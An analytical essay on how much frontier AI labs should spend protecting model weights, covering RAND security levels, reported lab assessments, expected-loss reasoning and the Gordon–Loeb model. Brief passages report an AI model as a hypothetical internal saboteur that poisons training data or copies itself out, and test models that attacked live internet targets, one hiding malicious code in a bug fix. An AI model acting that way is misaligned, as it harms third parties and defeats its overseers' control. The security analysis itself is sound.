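# The economics of security investment at frontier AI developers

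## What is being protected, from whom, and how well it is protected now

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Like any firm with something worth stealing, a lab has to decide how much to spend on protecting it. Economists have had formal models of that decision since the early 2000s, mostly designed with ordinary data breaches in mind. These economic models still help when the asset is a frontier AI model, but they fit less well because some of the likely thieves are governments and much of the damage from a theft would fall on people who never did business with the company.

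The most important asset is the model's weights. Training repeatedly adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the model does well at its tasks, and the final numbers are the weights. They determine how the model processes data, recognises patterns and produces answers (Zougkalas, 2026, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*). The lab stores them as computer files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

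### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

Producing the weights takes huge computing infrastructure, specialised staff and billions of dollars, but copying them takes almost nothing. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would fill one terabyte. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over two hours. The attraction for a thief, according to Zougkalas, is acquiring much of the technology's value without the matching investment.

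Stealing a model's weights means copying them, so the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The owner cannot get the copy back, or disable it the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them for public download about a week later. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

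A thief still needs chips, software and engineers. Holding the illustrative one-terabyte model in memory would take one or two AI servers. Running thousands of copies at once, to serve customers or do research, takes a data centre. The software has to apply the model's weights in the right order, which requires knowing its architecture, and the engineers have to make it run at a tolerable speed. A criminal gang could probably manage a small installation, or sell the files to somebody with more hardware. A government with its own data centres and engineers could get far more out of the same theft.

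Neither would have to put up with the lab's safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of Anthropic's report, two of the company's products in the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, have identical weights. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to invited organisations because tests before release had found a large step up in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. It released Fable 5 more widely, behind a broader set of classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the traffic and block dangerous requests. The classifiers are not part of the weights, so somebody who stole the files for Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5. Models are also trained to refuse some requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights, but anyone who has the files can weaken them with a modest amount of further training.

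### Secrets, sabotage and copying through answers

Weights are one target among several, and a defence that protects one may not protect another. Algorithmic secrets are the methods a lab uses to design and train its models. An employee can memorise them or send them in a chat message, so a lab cannot guard them by watching for large file transfers. A thief who has only the secrets must still pay for a training run, but can use them to build models that the victim has not built yet.

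The known example is a breach at OpenAI in early 2023. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) relays press reports that an intruder took design details from an online forum where staff discussed the company's technologies. The intruder apparently did not reach training data or algorithms, and OpenAI had not confirmed the breach.

Labs also hold research results that their models helped to find, and some of these are now sensitive. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that recent, undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though the agency and other officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Anyone who stole those discoveries could use them against data belonging to banks, governments and private individuals without needing the model weights.

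Sabotage differs from theft because the attacker changes something and leaves it in place. An intruder might alter the weights, slip corrupted examples into the training data, or plant a hidden flaw in the code that trains the next model. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) considers the last two routes with an AI model working inside the company as the attacker, and adds the possibility that a model copies itself out. A human intruder with the same access could do the same damage. A cap on outgoing data hampers a thief but does not stop a saboteur, who needs permission to write files but doesn't need to export them.

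Someone can copy a model without breaking in by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The industry calls this distillation.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating how well a lab protects its model weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to national-security work. The scale, published in 2024, runs from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), and each level is defined by the attackers that a lab at that level should be able to stop.

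| Level | Attackers a lab at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who go after easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The security levels are cumulative and cover both physical and digital routes to the weights. The big step is from SL3 to SL4. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes SL3 as enough to keep out criminals and other groups without state backing, and SL4 and SL5 as the tiers meant to counter governments. Some specialists doubt that a company can reach SL5 without a government's help.

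The scale rates a defence by the attackers it can stop, so a lab's level can fall as attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. There is some evidence that attackers are improving. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes the same method among every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, with some of the software free for anyone to download. If criminals can now use techniques that were limited to states a year earlier, defences designed against the criminals of 2024 may no longer earn a level 3. Anthropic sees only the attackers it happens to investigate, so its findings suggest that attackers are improving but don't measure by how much.

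State interest in the labs is also real. The security firm CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had posed the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year. The labs seem to expect such attackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that they have been recruiting from US intelligence.

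A *New York Times* report of 4 December 2026 suggests how hard the top of the scale might be to reach. US officials told the newspaper that they suspect hackers tied to China of using an AI-driven tool called Artex to get into several government agencies, including sensitive networks of the CIA and the FBI. China has historically denied such allegations. If the officials are right, organisations with far more practice at secrecy than any AI company have failed to keep out the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to defend against.

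### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

On the same day, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters repeated the finding in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, but said it could not verify it independently. According to Faisal, one critic agreed to be named. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House National Security Council and has closely examined both labs' security, told the *Financial Times* that the two are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well short of the security needed against a country like China.

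Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precise rating. An outsider cannot see every control a company has in place, or which controls exist on paper but fail in practice, so the rating could as easily be too high as too low. It remains uncertain whether Anthropic is at level 3 or slightly below it.

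Anthropic published its August 2026 *Risk Report* on the 14th of that month, and rud.is summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic protects its models under a standard called ASL-3. (The number belongs to Anthropic's own scale and does not correspond to RAND's.) The standard aims to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of "zero-day" flaws, which are unfixed because the software's maker does not yet know about them. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher bar of protecting against these attackers. According to Faisal, it also said it was investing heavily to meet that bar.

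RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminal syndicates, so a lab that leaves more sophisticated insiders out of scope could, by its own description, fall slightly short of level 3. That fits the rating in the *Financial Times* fairly well. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner: the two unnamed sources, Rosen's judgement and a competitor's opinion that nobody in the industry does better.

Anthropic lists ten controls in the August report, and most of them can be understood as ways to disrupt a particular step of a theft. Access to the weights needs approval from two people, so one stolen password or one bribed employee is not enough. Hardware keys and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts shorten the time a stolen credential is useful. Computers run only approved programs, which makes it harder to bring in hacking tools. The network is divided into segments and blocks sensitive operations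 from unapproved locations. Finally, a limit on outgoing bandwidth slows copying. At ten megabits per second, the illustrative one-terabyte model would take more than nine days to leave, which gives the central monitoring system time to detect the theft. It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well these controls work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten without indicating which six.

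Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect. Labs keep adding computing capacity at outside providers whose security varies, and each new site is another place to steal from. The company also thinks models are improving faster than defences, which helps motivated attackers. And as it tightens legitimate access and makes distillation less rewarding, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

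### The public record of thefts

None of the best-known incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The LLaMA files leaked after Meta had given them to outsiders, and the intruder at OpenAI in 2023 apparently obtained descriptions rather than weights.

In an incident that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this access lasted several weeks, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two of them. Nobody took any weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the path the contractors had used, which it did within 90 minutes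 of learning about the problem. That would not have worked if they had stolen the weights.

Reuters' December 2026 account likewise describes vulnerable labs but does not report that anyone took their weights. The public record is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a lab may not detect a theft or disclose it. Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach but not the public, and the news came out the following year. A state that had copied a model would also have strong reasons to keep it secret. The public record therefore offers very few cases from which to estimate the probability of theft.

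### Who chooses and who pays

Rosen recommends stronger protections, including cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such steps could slow the development of new models, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that stronger security could be very costly for the companies. For a lab racing its competitors, the lost time may hurt more than the money spent on equipment and guards.

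The lab pays all of that price but would bear only part of the loss from a theft. Its own part, the private loss, includes lost customers, a shorter lead over rivals and a damaged reputation. The rest, the external loss, falls on others. Tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately switched on, give some indication of what that could involve. In ten of 122 runs of one exercise, models acted on their own against real targets on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, including an attempt to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project. This happened in only a handful of runs and under artificial conditions, but a thief would also have a model without safeguards and with an internet connection. The owners of the systems it attacked would have had no say in how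 well the lab guarded its files.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs' spending on cybersecurity does not match what they say about the dangers of their models. She told the *Financial Times* that they could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more." A lab's managers could reply that they already spend what the risk to the company justifies. Both could be right, because the company decides how much to spend on security, but other people bear part of the loss if it fails.

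## Expected loss, and what it leaves out when losses are rare and extreme

To judge whether a security measure is worth its price, a lab has to express the risk of theft in money. The standard measure is expected loss, which is the probability of a theft multiplied by the loss it would cause. If a theft could have several outcomes, an analyst multiplies the probability of each outcome by its loss and adds up the results.

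Annual loss expectancy is the expected loss over one year, calculated by multiplying the estimated cost of one incident by the number of incidents expected that year. The US National Bureau of Standards recommended it to federal computer centres in 1979, and security courses still teach it. The method suits laptop thefts, which happen regularly at a large company, but it suits model theft less well because a second thief who takes the same weights usually adds less harm than the first. For a single model, it makes more sense to multiply by the probability of at least one theft during the year.

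### What the developer itself would lose

In *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm*, Farrow explains that a breach can reduce a company's profits by lowering the price it charges, reducing how much it sells or raising its costs. A fall in the share price results from those changes, so adding it as a separate item counts the same loss twice.

The largest part of a frontier lab's loss from stolen weights would probably be lost sales, including those it would have made while it was still ahead. The best-documented precedent is from wind power. In 2011 Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, recruited an employee of its American supplier, AMSC, to steal the source code of AMSC's control software. A US judge later put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. But much of the damage came from orders that Sinovel, AMSC's largest customer, stopped accepting.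 A lab's losses would differ in this respect, because whoever stole its weights would rarely be its main customer.

A lab whose weights are stolen might also keep more of its customers than the value of the weights suggests, because the thief doesn't copy the lab's customer relationships. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment research note, a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but switching costs last longer for customers who have built Claude into how they write software.

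Remediation means investigating the break-in, rebuilding systems and replacing credentials. The evidence on its cost is better because ordinary breaches involve the same work, but the sums are small. IBM, which surveys breached companies every year, put the average cost of a breach at about $4.4 million in 2025, including lost business.

Lawsuits can cost much more. Equifax, a credit bureau, agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million after hackers took records on about 147 million people. Most claims of that kind would not arise from a theft of model weights, because weights are not customer records. It is unclear whether the victim of an attack that used a stolen model could successfully sue the lab that lost it.

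Losing major contracts can bankrupt a company. USIS, which carried out background checks for the US government, disclosed a breach in August 2014. The government declined to renew its main contracts the next month, and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015, although USIS was also fighting a fraud case at the time. A government can also stop a lab's sales to other customers. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou 2026), a newsletter article based on Anthropic's IPO filing, the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions. Officials might respond similarly to a theft.

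Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about $185 million a day, and has $895.4 billion of computing commitments (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Some of these agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and missing certain obligations could put the company in default elsewhere (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Losing a few customers would cost roughly the revenue they bring in, but losing many at once could leave the company unable to pay for its computing, so the private loss could grow much faster than the number of customers who leave.

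### What everyone else would lose

The external loss includes harm from people who misuse the model after removing its safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These test results and the AI-assisted cyberattacks already under way make serious misuse plausible, but they do not show how likely a particular theft is to lead to such misuse or how much damage would result.

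EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, is a useful precedent for damage to third parties. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Two months later, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, a destructive program that they released in Ukraine and that spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Most of the victims had no connection with the agency and had to absorb the cost themselves or claim on their insurance. This is only one case, though, and Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw before the attack. A similar fix may not be possible for everything a stolen model could do.

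The military advantage a rival state might gain from stealing a model has no market price. An analyst could estimate what the rival would have had to spend to build the model, but that measures what the thief saved. The model could turn out to be worth far more than that in a conflict, or very little. The analyst also has to decide whose gains and losses to include. Farrow notes that economists who study crime usually leave out the thief's gains, though some disagree, and that the choice matters especially for intellectual property and international cybercrime.

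Some outsiders might even benefit from a theft, because a competitor can use stolen intellectual property to sell consumers a cheaper product. Part of the lab's lost profit would then be a transfer to consumers, so adding private and external losses would overstate the total loss. This probably matters when the stolen property goes to a commercial rival, and much less when it goes to a criminal gang or an army.

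### What Anthropic has told investors

US securities law requires a company to describe the main risks to its business before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore includes a list of what the company thinks could go wrong, the most detailed that a lab has published.

In Zhou's paraphrase, Anthropic describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. It also warns that outsiders who copy or extract its models could launch products at lower cost and reproduce the capabilities without its safety controls. Anthropic would bear the loss from cheaper rivals, but the loss from copies without safety controls is mostly external, falling on others. Anthropic adds, however, that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology could lead to regulatory action and damage its reputation.

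Some of the warnings concern much larger harms. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company as telling investors that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also told them the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

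Anthropic's IPO filing is good evidence of which losses the company has in mind, but almost no evidence of how large it thinks they are. Companies that go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, according to Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market launches at the University of Florida, in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Lawyers prefer to list too much because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk. But a company selling shares also wants to look like a good investment, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic downplayed the danger "quite a lot". None of these accounts reports a probability of theft or an estimate of its cost.

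Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. They can therefore take some of the external loss into account, but the law does not specify how much.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented, and they describe no actual lab.

| Illustrative quantity | Value |
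|---|---|
| Yearly chance of theft without further spending | 20% |
| Private loss from a theft | $10 billion |
| Chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe | 0.9% |
| Harm to others in a catastrophe | $10 trillion |
| External loss from a theft, on average | $90 billion |
| Expected private loss per year | $2 billion |
| Expected total loss per year | $20 billion |

The external loss of $90 billion is 0.9% of $10 trillion. Adding the private loss of $10 billion gives $100 billion per theft, so a 20% annual chance of theft gives an expected loss of $20 billion a year.

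Losses of $10 billion and $10 trillion are both plausible in size. Anthropic takes in $10 billion in less than eight weeks. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, somewhat more than the larger loss. No similar comparisons support the two probabilities.

In any given year the illustrative lab loses either nothing or $10 billion, never the $2 billion that the formula gives. The external loss is even more uneven. In 991 thefts out of 1,000 nobody outside the company suffers any harm, and the other nine account for the entire average of $90 billion per theft. If the chance of a catastrophe were ten times lower, the expected total loss would be $3.8 billion a year. If it were ten times higher, the total would be $182 billion. The expected private loss would stay at $2 billion in both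 cases, which is one reason a company can calculate its own losses carefully without having thought much about the chance of a catastrophe, the number that matters most to everyone else.

### Nothing to count

Fire insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. A lab has almost no known thefts to count, and the lack of reports is hard to interpret because some thefts may never become public. Suppose that five labs had each faced the illustrative 20% annual chance of theft for three years. If every theft became public, the probability of hearing about none would be about 3.5%, so hearing about none would suggest that 20% is too high. If only half of all thefts became public, the probability would be about 21%, and hearing about none would be only weak evidence against the 20% figure.

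The 0.9% is much harder to check. We would need to see about 330 thefts in a row without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.9%. At the illustrative rate, one lab would need more than 1,600 years to suffer that many. Attackers and defences would change so much in that time that even a good historical average would be out of date.

When losses are rare and extreme, somebody has to supply the numbers for an expected-loss calculation by judgement. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The calculation does not remove this dilemma, but it forces whoever makes the judgement to write the numbers down, so other people can dispute them.

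### When the average itself breaks down

Better data would not always help, because some distributions do not have a usable average. Adult heights do, since nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else and one more person barely changes the mean. Losses can have fat tails, which means that enormous values remain fairly likely. A common model is the power law, in which the probability that a loss *L* exceeds an amount *x* is

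P(L > x) = (m / x)^α

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss, and α determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If α is 2, the chance of exceeding an amount falls a hundredfold whenever the amount grows tenfold, so the very largest losses add little to the average. If α is 1, the chance falls only tenfold, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion contribute as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount again, and the total grows without limit. The average is infinite for any α of 1 or less.

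Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite average. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated in 2010 that α is about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a breach, which implies an infinite average. In 2016 Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that breach sizes fit a log-normal curve, which has a heavy tail but a finite average. Both groups counted records instead of dollars, and neither studied AI models. Real losses have an upper limit, but nobody has observed it, and the average depends heavily on where it is. With an α of 0.7, raising the limit a hundredfold roughly quadruples the average.

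In 2009, Martin Weitzman reached a stronger conclusion about climate change, now called the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and Weitzman showed that this uncertainty gives the probabilities fat tails even if the underlying process has thin ones. He assumed that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, without limit as their consumption approaches zero. As the analyst considers worse and worse futures, the value of an extra dollar in them rises faster than their probability falls, so its expected value is infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything today to secure a little consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend that. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on where the analyst cuts off the worst outcomes.

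William Nordhaus objected that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people's aversion to extreme poverty is unlimited, and that societies do not pay unlimited sums to avoid tiny risks of disaster. Robert Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, society's willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. He also pointed out that society faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend everything on each.

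Weitzman's practical warning still applies to model theft, even though the critics are right that the infinity comes from the assumptions. The illustrative example has a finite average only because it caps harm at $10 trillion, and an error in that cap matters as much as an equally large error in the 0.9%. The theorem concerns society's losses, not the company's. A company cannot lose more than it has, which is partly why external losses go unpaid.

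### Deaths and risk aversion

A catastrophe would probably kill people, and the $10 trillion has to include a price for their lives. US regulators value each death they prevent at about $13 million, a figure based largely on the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If workers want an extra $1,300 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them receive $13 million for one expected death. At that price, $10 trillion corresponds to about 770,000 deaths.

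I would be a mistake to lean on this conversion.

A worker's attitude to a small personal risk is weak evidence of what a society would pay to prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths at once. It is no evidence of what a society would pay to prevent extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate. Some philosophers reject any exchange rate between lives and money. An analyst can partly respect that objection by reporting expected deaths separately from the dollar figure, but whoever sets the budget must still decide how much to spend on reducing those deaths.

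An expected-loss calculation also treats a certain loss of $2 billion and a one-in-five chance of losing $10 billion as equally bad. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble. Farrow suggests that analysts may need to allow for this risk aversion when a breach threatens a firm's core intellectual property. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. A company with that much would find a $10 billion loss painful but survivable, so the correction is small.

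For society, the correction depends on who bears the losses. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone with half the income. The world produces roughly $120 trillion a year. On that assumption, if everyone lost the same share of their income, $10 trillion of harm would be as bad as about $10.9 trillion of small losses. If a tenth of the world's people, with average incomes, bore all of it, they would lose five-sixths of their income, and the harm would be as bad as $60 trillion of small losses.

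### Choosing a tolerable probability instead

The main alternative is to decide what probability of a breach is tolerable and then find the cheapest way to stay below it. Aviation regulators, for example, require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. RAND's security levels can also serve as targets, but they specify which attackers a lab must stop rather than a probability.

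Comparing expected losses and setting a target both require estimates of how likely a theft is now and how far each measure would reduce that chance. Comparing expected losses also requires estimating the size of the losses, including the very worst. A target avoids this once somebody has chosen it, but choosing it sensibly is difficult. If a regulator will tolerate a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the yearly chance of theft in the illustrative example would have to fall from 20% to about 1.1%. That figure depends on the 0.9% chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, which nobody can check. The regulator could instead limit the yearly chance of theft to 1%, but would then struggle to explain why the limit should not be 3%.

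The methods can give quite different answers. Suppose the illustrative lab could buy a package of measures that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 1%. Each year, this would avoid $1.9 billion of expected private loss and $19 billion of expected total loss.

| Yearly cost of the package (illustrative) | Lab counting only its private loss | Society counting the total loss | Regulator with a 1% limit |
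|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $5 billion | Decline | Buy | Buy |
| $30 billion | Decline | Decline | Buy |

At a price of $1 billion, the lab's own losses justify the purchase, so the argument about fat tails doesn't need to be settled. At $5 billion, whether to buy depends on whether the decision-maker counts harm to outsiders. At $30 billion, only the target justifies buying, and a critic could fairly ask what else the money might achieve.

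A target can also lead to too little security. Suppose a further measure cut the chance of theft from 1% to 0.5% for $20 million a year. It would save the lab $50 million in expected private loss alone, but a lab that had already met its 1% limit would have no reason under the rule to buy it. The Gordon–Loeb model addresses the optimal amount to spend when each extra dollar buys less protection than the last.

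The Netherlands combines the two methods for its flood defences. In 1956 the mathematician David van Dantzig weighed construction costs against expected flood damage to calculate how high dikes should be. Since 2017 Dutch law has also aimed to keep each resident's yearly chance of dying in a flood below 1 in 100,000, with stricter standards where the expected damage justifies them. A regulator of AI labs could likewise use expected losses to test a target. Spending $30 billion a year on the illustrative package makes sense only if a theft costs at least $158 billion on average, so the regulator would have to defend that figure.

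## The Gordon–Loeb model: how much to spend against a given expected loss

Protection cannot be worth more than the expected loss, since a lab cannot avoid more loss than it faces. A sensible budget is usually well below that limit, because the first purchases close the easiest routes to the model weights and later ones buy less protection per dollar. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where a company should stop spending, and economists still start from their model. Its best-known result is that a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, though people often quote that figure without its conditions.

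The illustrative lab starts with an expected private loss of $2 billion a year. Suppose that spending $100 million a year would halve the chance of theft, and that each further $100 million helps less.

| Yearly spending (illustrative) | Chance of theft | Expected private loss | Saved by the latest $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $2,000 million | |
| $100 million | 10% | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
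| $200 million | 6.7% | $667 million | $333 million |
| $300 million | 5% | $500 million | $167 million |
| $400 million | 4% | $400 million | $100 million |
| $500 million | 3.3% | $333 million | $67 million |

The lab should keep buying as long as the next $100 million saves more than $100 million. The fourth $100 million only breaks even, so the best stopping point is partway through it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the same procedure to a fictional household appliance maker, which spends $1 million at a time on protecting each database until the next million would save less than it costs.

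### The model and its assumptions

The vulnerability *v* is the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing more on security, and *L* is the loss from a breach. The company chooses its additional spending, *z*. The breach probability function, *S*(*z*, *v*), gives the probability of a breach after that spending.

Gordon and Loeb originally defined *v* as the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and included the probability of an attempt in *L*. *Integrating cost–benefit analysis into the NIST Cybersecurity Framework via the Gordon–Loeb Model* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2020) uses *v* for the overall probability of a breach over a period such as a year. The illustrative 20% follows this later definition.

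The 2002 model assumes that a perfectly safe asset stays safe at any level of spending, so *S*(*z*, 0) = 0, and that the chance of a breach stays at *v* if nothing is spent, so *S*(0, *v*) = *v*. For a partly vulnerable asset, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. The chance approaches but never reaches zero as spending grows.

The company then picks the spending that minimises its total cost:

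z + S(z, v)·L

One more dollar raises the first term by a dollar and lowers the second by −S_z·L, where S_z is the change in the breach probability per dollar (a negative number). At the optimum, z*, the two effects are equal:

−S_z(z*, v)·L = 1

The company should increase its security spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. If even the first additional dollar would save less than that, the company should spend nothing more.

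The company in this model is risk-neutral, faces a single threat and makes one decision for one period. Its spending affects whether an attack succeeds but not whether one occurs. Gordon and Loeb concede that this is not always true. A company that regards every employee with access as a threat, for instance, can reduce the threat by restricting access. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts.

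### Two breach probability functions

To get a budget out of the model, somebody has to choose a formula for *S*. Gordon and Loeb solved the problem for two families. They called the first one class I:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α (above 0) and β (at least 1) measure how much protection a dollar buys. This α has nothing to do with the α that describes fat tails. The optimal spending is

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

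provided that αβvL is more than 1. Otherwise it is zero.

The illustrative lab has a class I function with β = 1. Since spending $100 million halves its risk, α is 1 divided by $100 million. The expected private loss, vL, is $2 billion, so αvL is 20, and its square root is about 4.47. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by $100 million gives an optimum of $347 million a year, which is 17% of the expected private loss.

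The chance of theft falls from 20% to about 4.5%. The lab still expects to lose $447 million a year, which brings its total cost, including security spending, to $794 million instead of $2 billion. At 4.5% a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is more than one in three. A lab that correctly judges its own interests could still accept that risk, because this level of spending is its private optimum.

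The class II function is

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1)

and its solution, where ln is the natural logarithm, is

z* = ln(αvL·ln(1/v)) / (α·ln(1/v))

or zero if αvL·ln(1/v) is 1 or less.

The two classes differ in how quickly the cost of further protection rises. Under class I with β = 1, the second halving of the risk costs twice as much as the first, and the third costs four times as much. Under class II, every halving costs the same. If the illustrative lab had a class II function and could still buy its first halving for $100 million, it would spend $379 million, only slightly more than under class I, but the remaining chance of theft would be 1.4% instead of 4.5%.

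There is little evidence about which curve is realistic. *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2010) discusses a Japanese study of email viruses by Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura that favoured class II. The study compared class II only with class I, so a third family might have fitted better, and Willemson concluded that researchers needed more data before preferring any of them. Even good data on email viruses would be weak evidence about the theft of model weights.

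The price of the first halving is just as uncertain, so the next table varies it and keeps the rest of the illustrative example the same.

| Cost of the first halving (illustrative) | Optimal yearly spending | Share of expected private loss | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $131 million | 7% | 1.4% |
| $100 million | $347 million | 17% | 4.5% |
| $500 million | $500 million | 25% | 10% |
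| $1 billion | $414 million | 21% | 14% |
| $2 billion | $0 | 0% | 20% |

An outsider who sees only a small security budget therefore cannot tell whether protection is cheap or so expensive that the lab has mostly given up. For β = 1, the share of the expected loss spent on security equals (√x − 1)/x, where x is αvL, and peaks at 25% when x is 4.

### Why the optimum stays below 37%

Gordon and Loeb proved that for both classes, optimal spending is at most vL/e, or about 36.8% of the expected loss, where *e* (about 2.718) is the base of natural logarithms. For class I, the largest share of the expected loss that is ever optimal to spend is (β/(β+1))^(β+1). This share is 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 1/e as β grows. For class II, the largest share is 1/e. Gordon and Loeb did not know whether the bound applied to every function that met their assumptions.

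The Gordon–Loeb limit, which says a firm should spend at most 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss on security, does not apply to every breach probability function, but it does apply to a broad group called log-convex functions. Yuliy Baryshnikov and, independently, Lelarge (2012) in *Coordination in Network Security Games* proved this, as Ebel and Mitra (2022) note in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*.

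A function is log-convex in *z* if its logarithm is convex. Here this means that each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Ordinary diminishing returns are a weaker requirement, because they only require each dollar to remove no more percentage points than the one before. Suppose one purchase cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 12%, and a second at the same price cuts it from 12% to 5%. The second removes fewer percentage points (seven instead of eight), so returns are diminishing. But it removes 58% of the remaining risk, against 40% for the first, so the function is not log-convex.

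The proof is short. Let *S* be the breach probability at the optimum. The last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss, so it lowers the breach probability by 1/L, which is a proportion 1/(S·L) of the risk that remains. Because the function is log-convex, every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion. Proportional reductions add up as logarithms, and the whole fall from *v* to *S* measures ln(v/S), so

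ln(v/S) ≥ z* / (S·L)

and therefore

z* ≤ S·L·ln(v/S)

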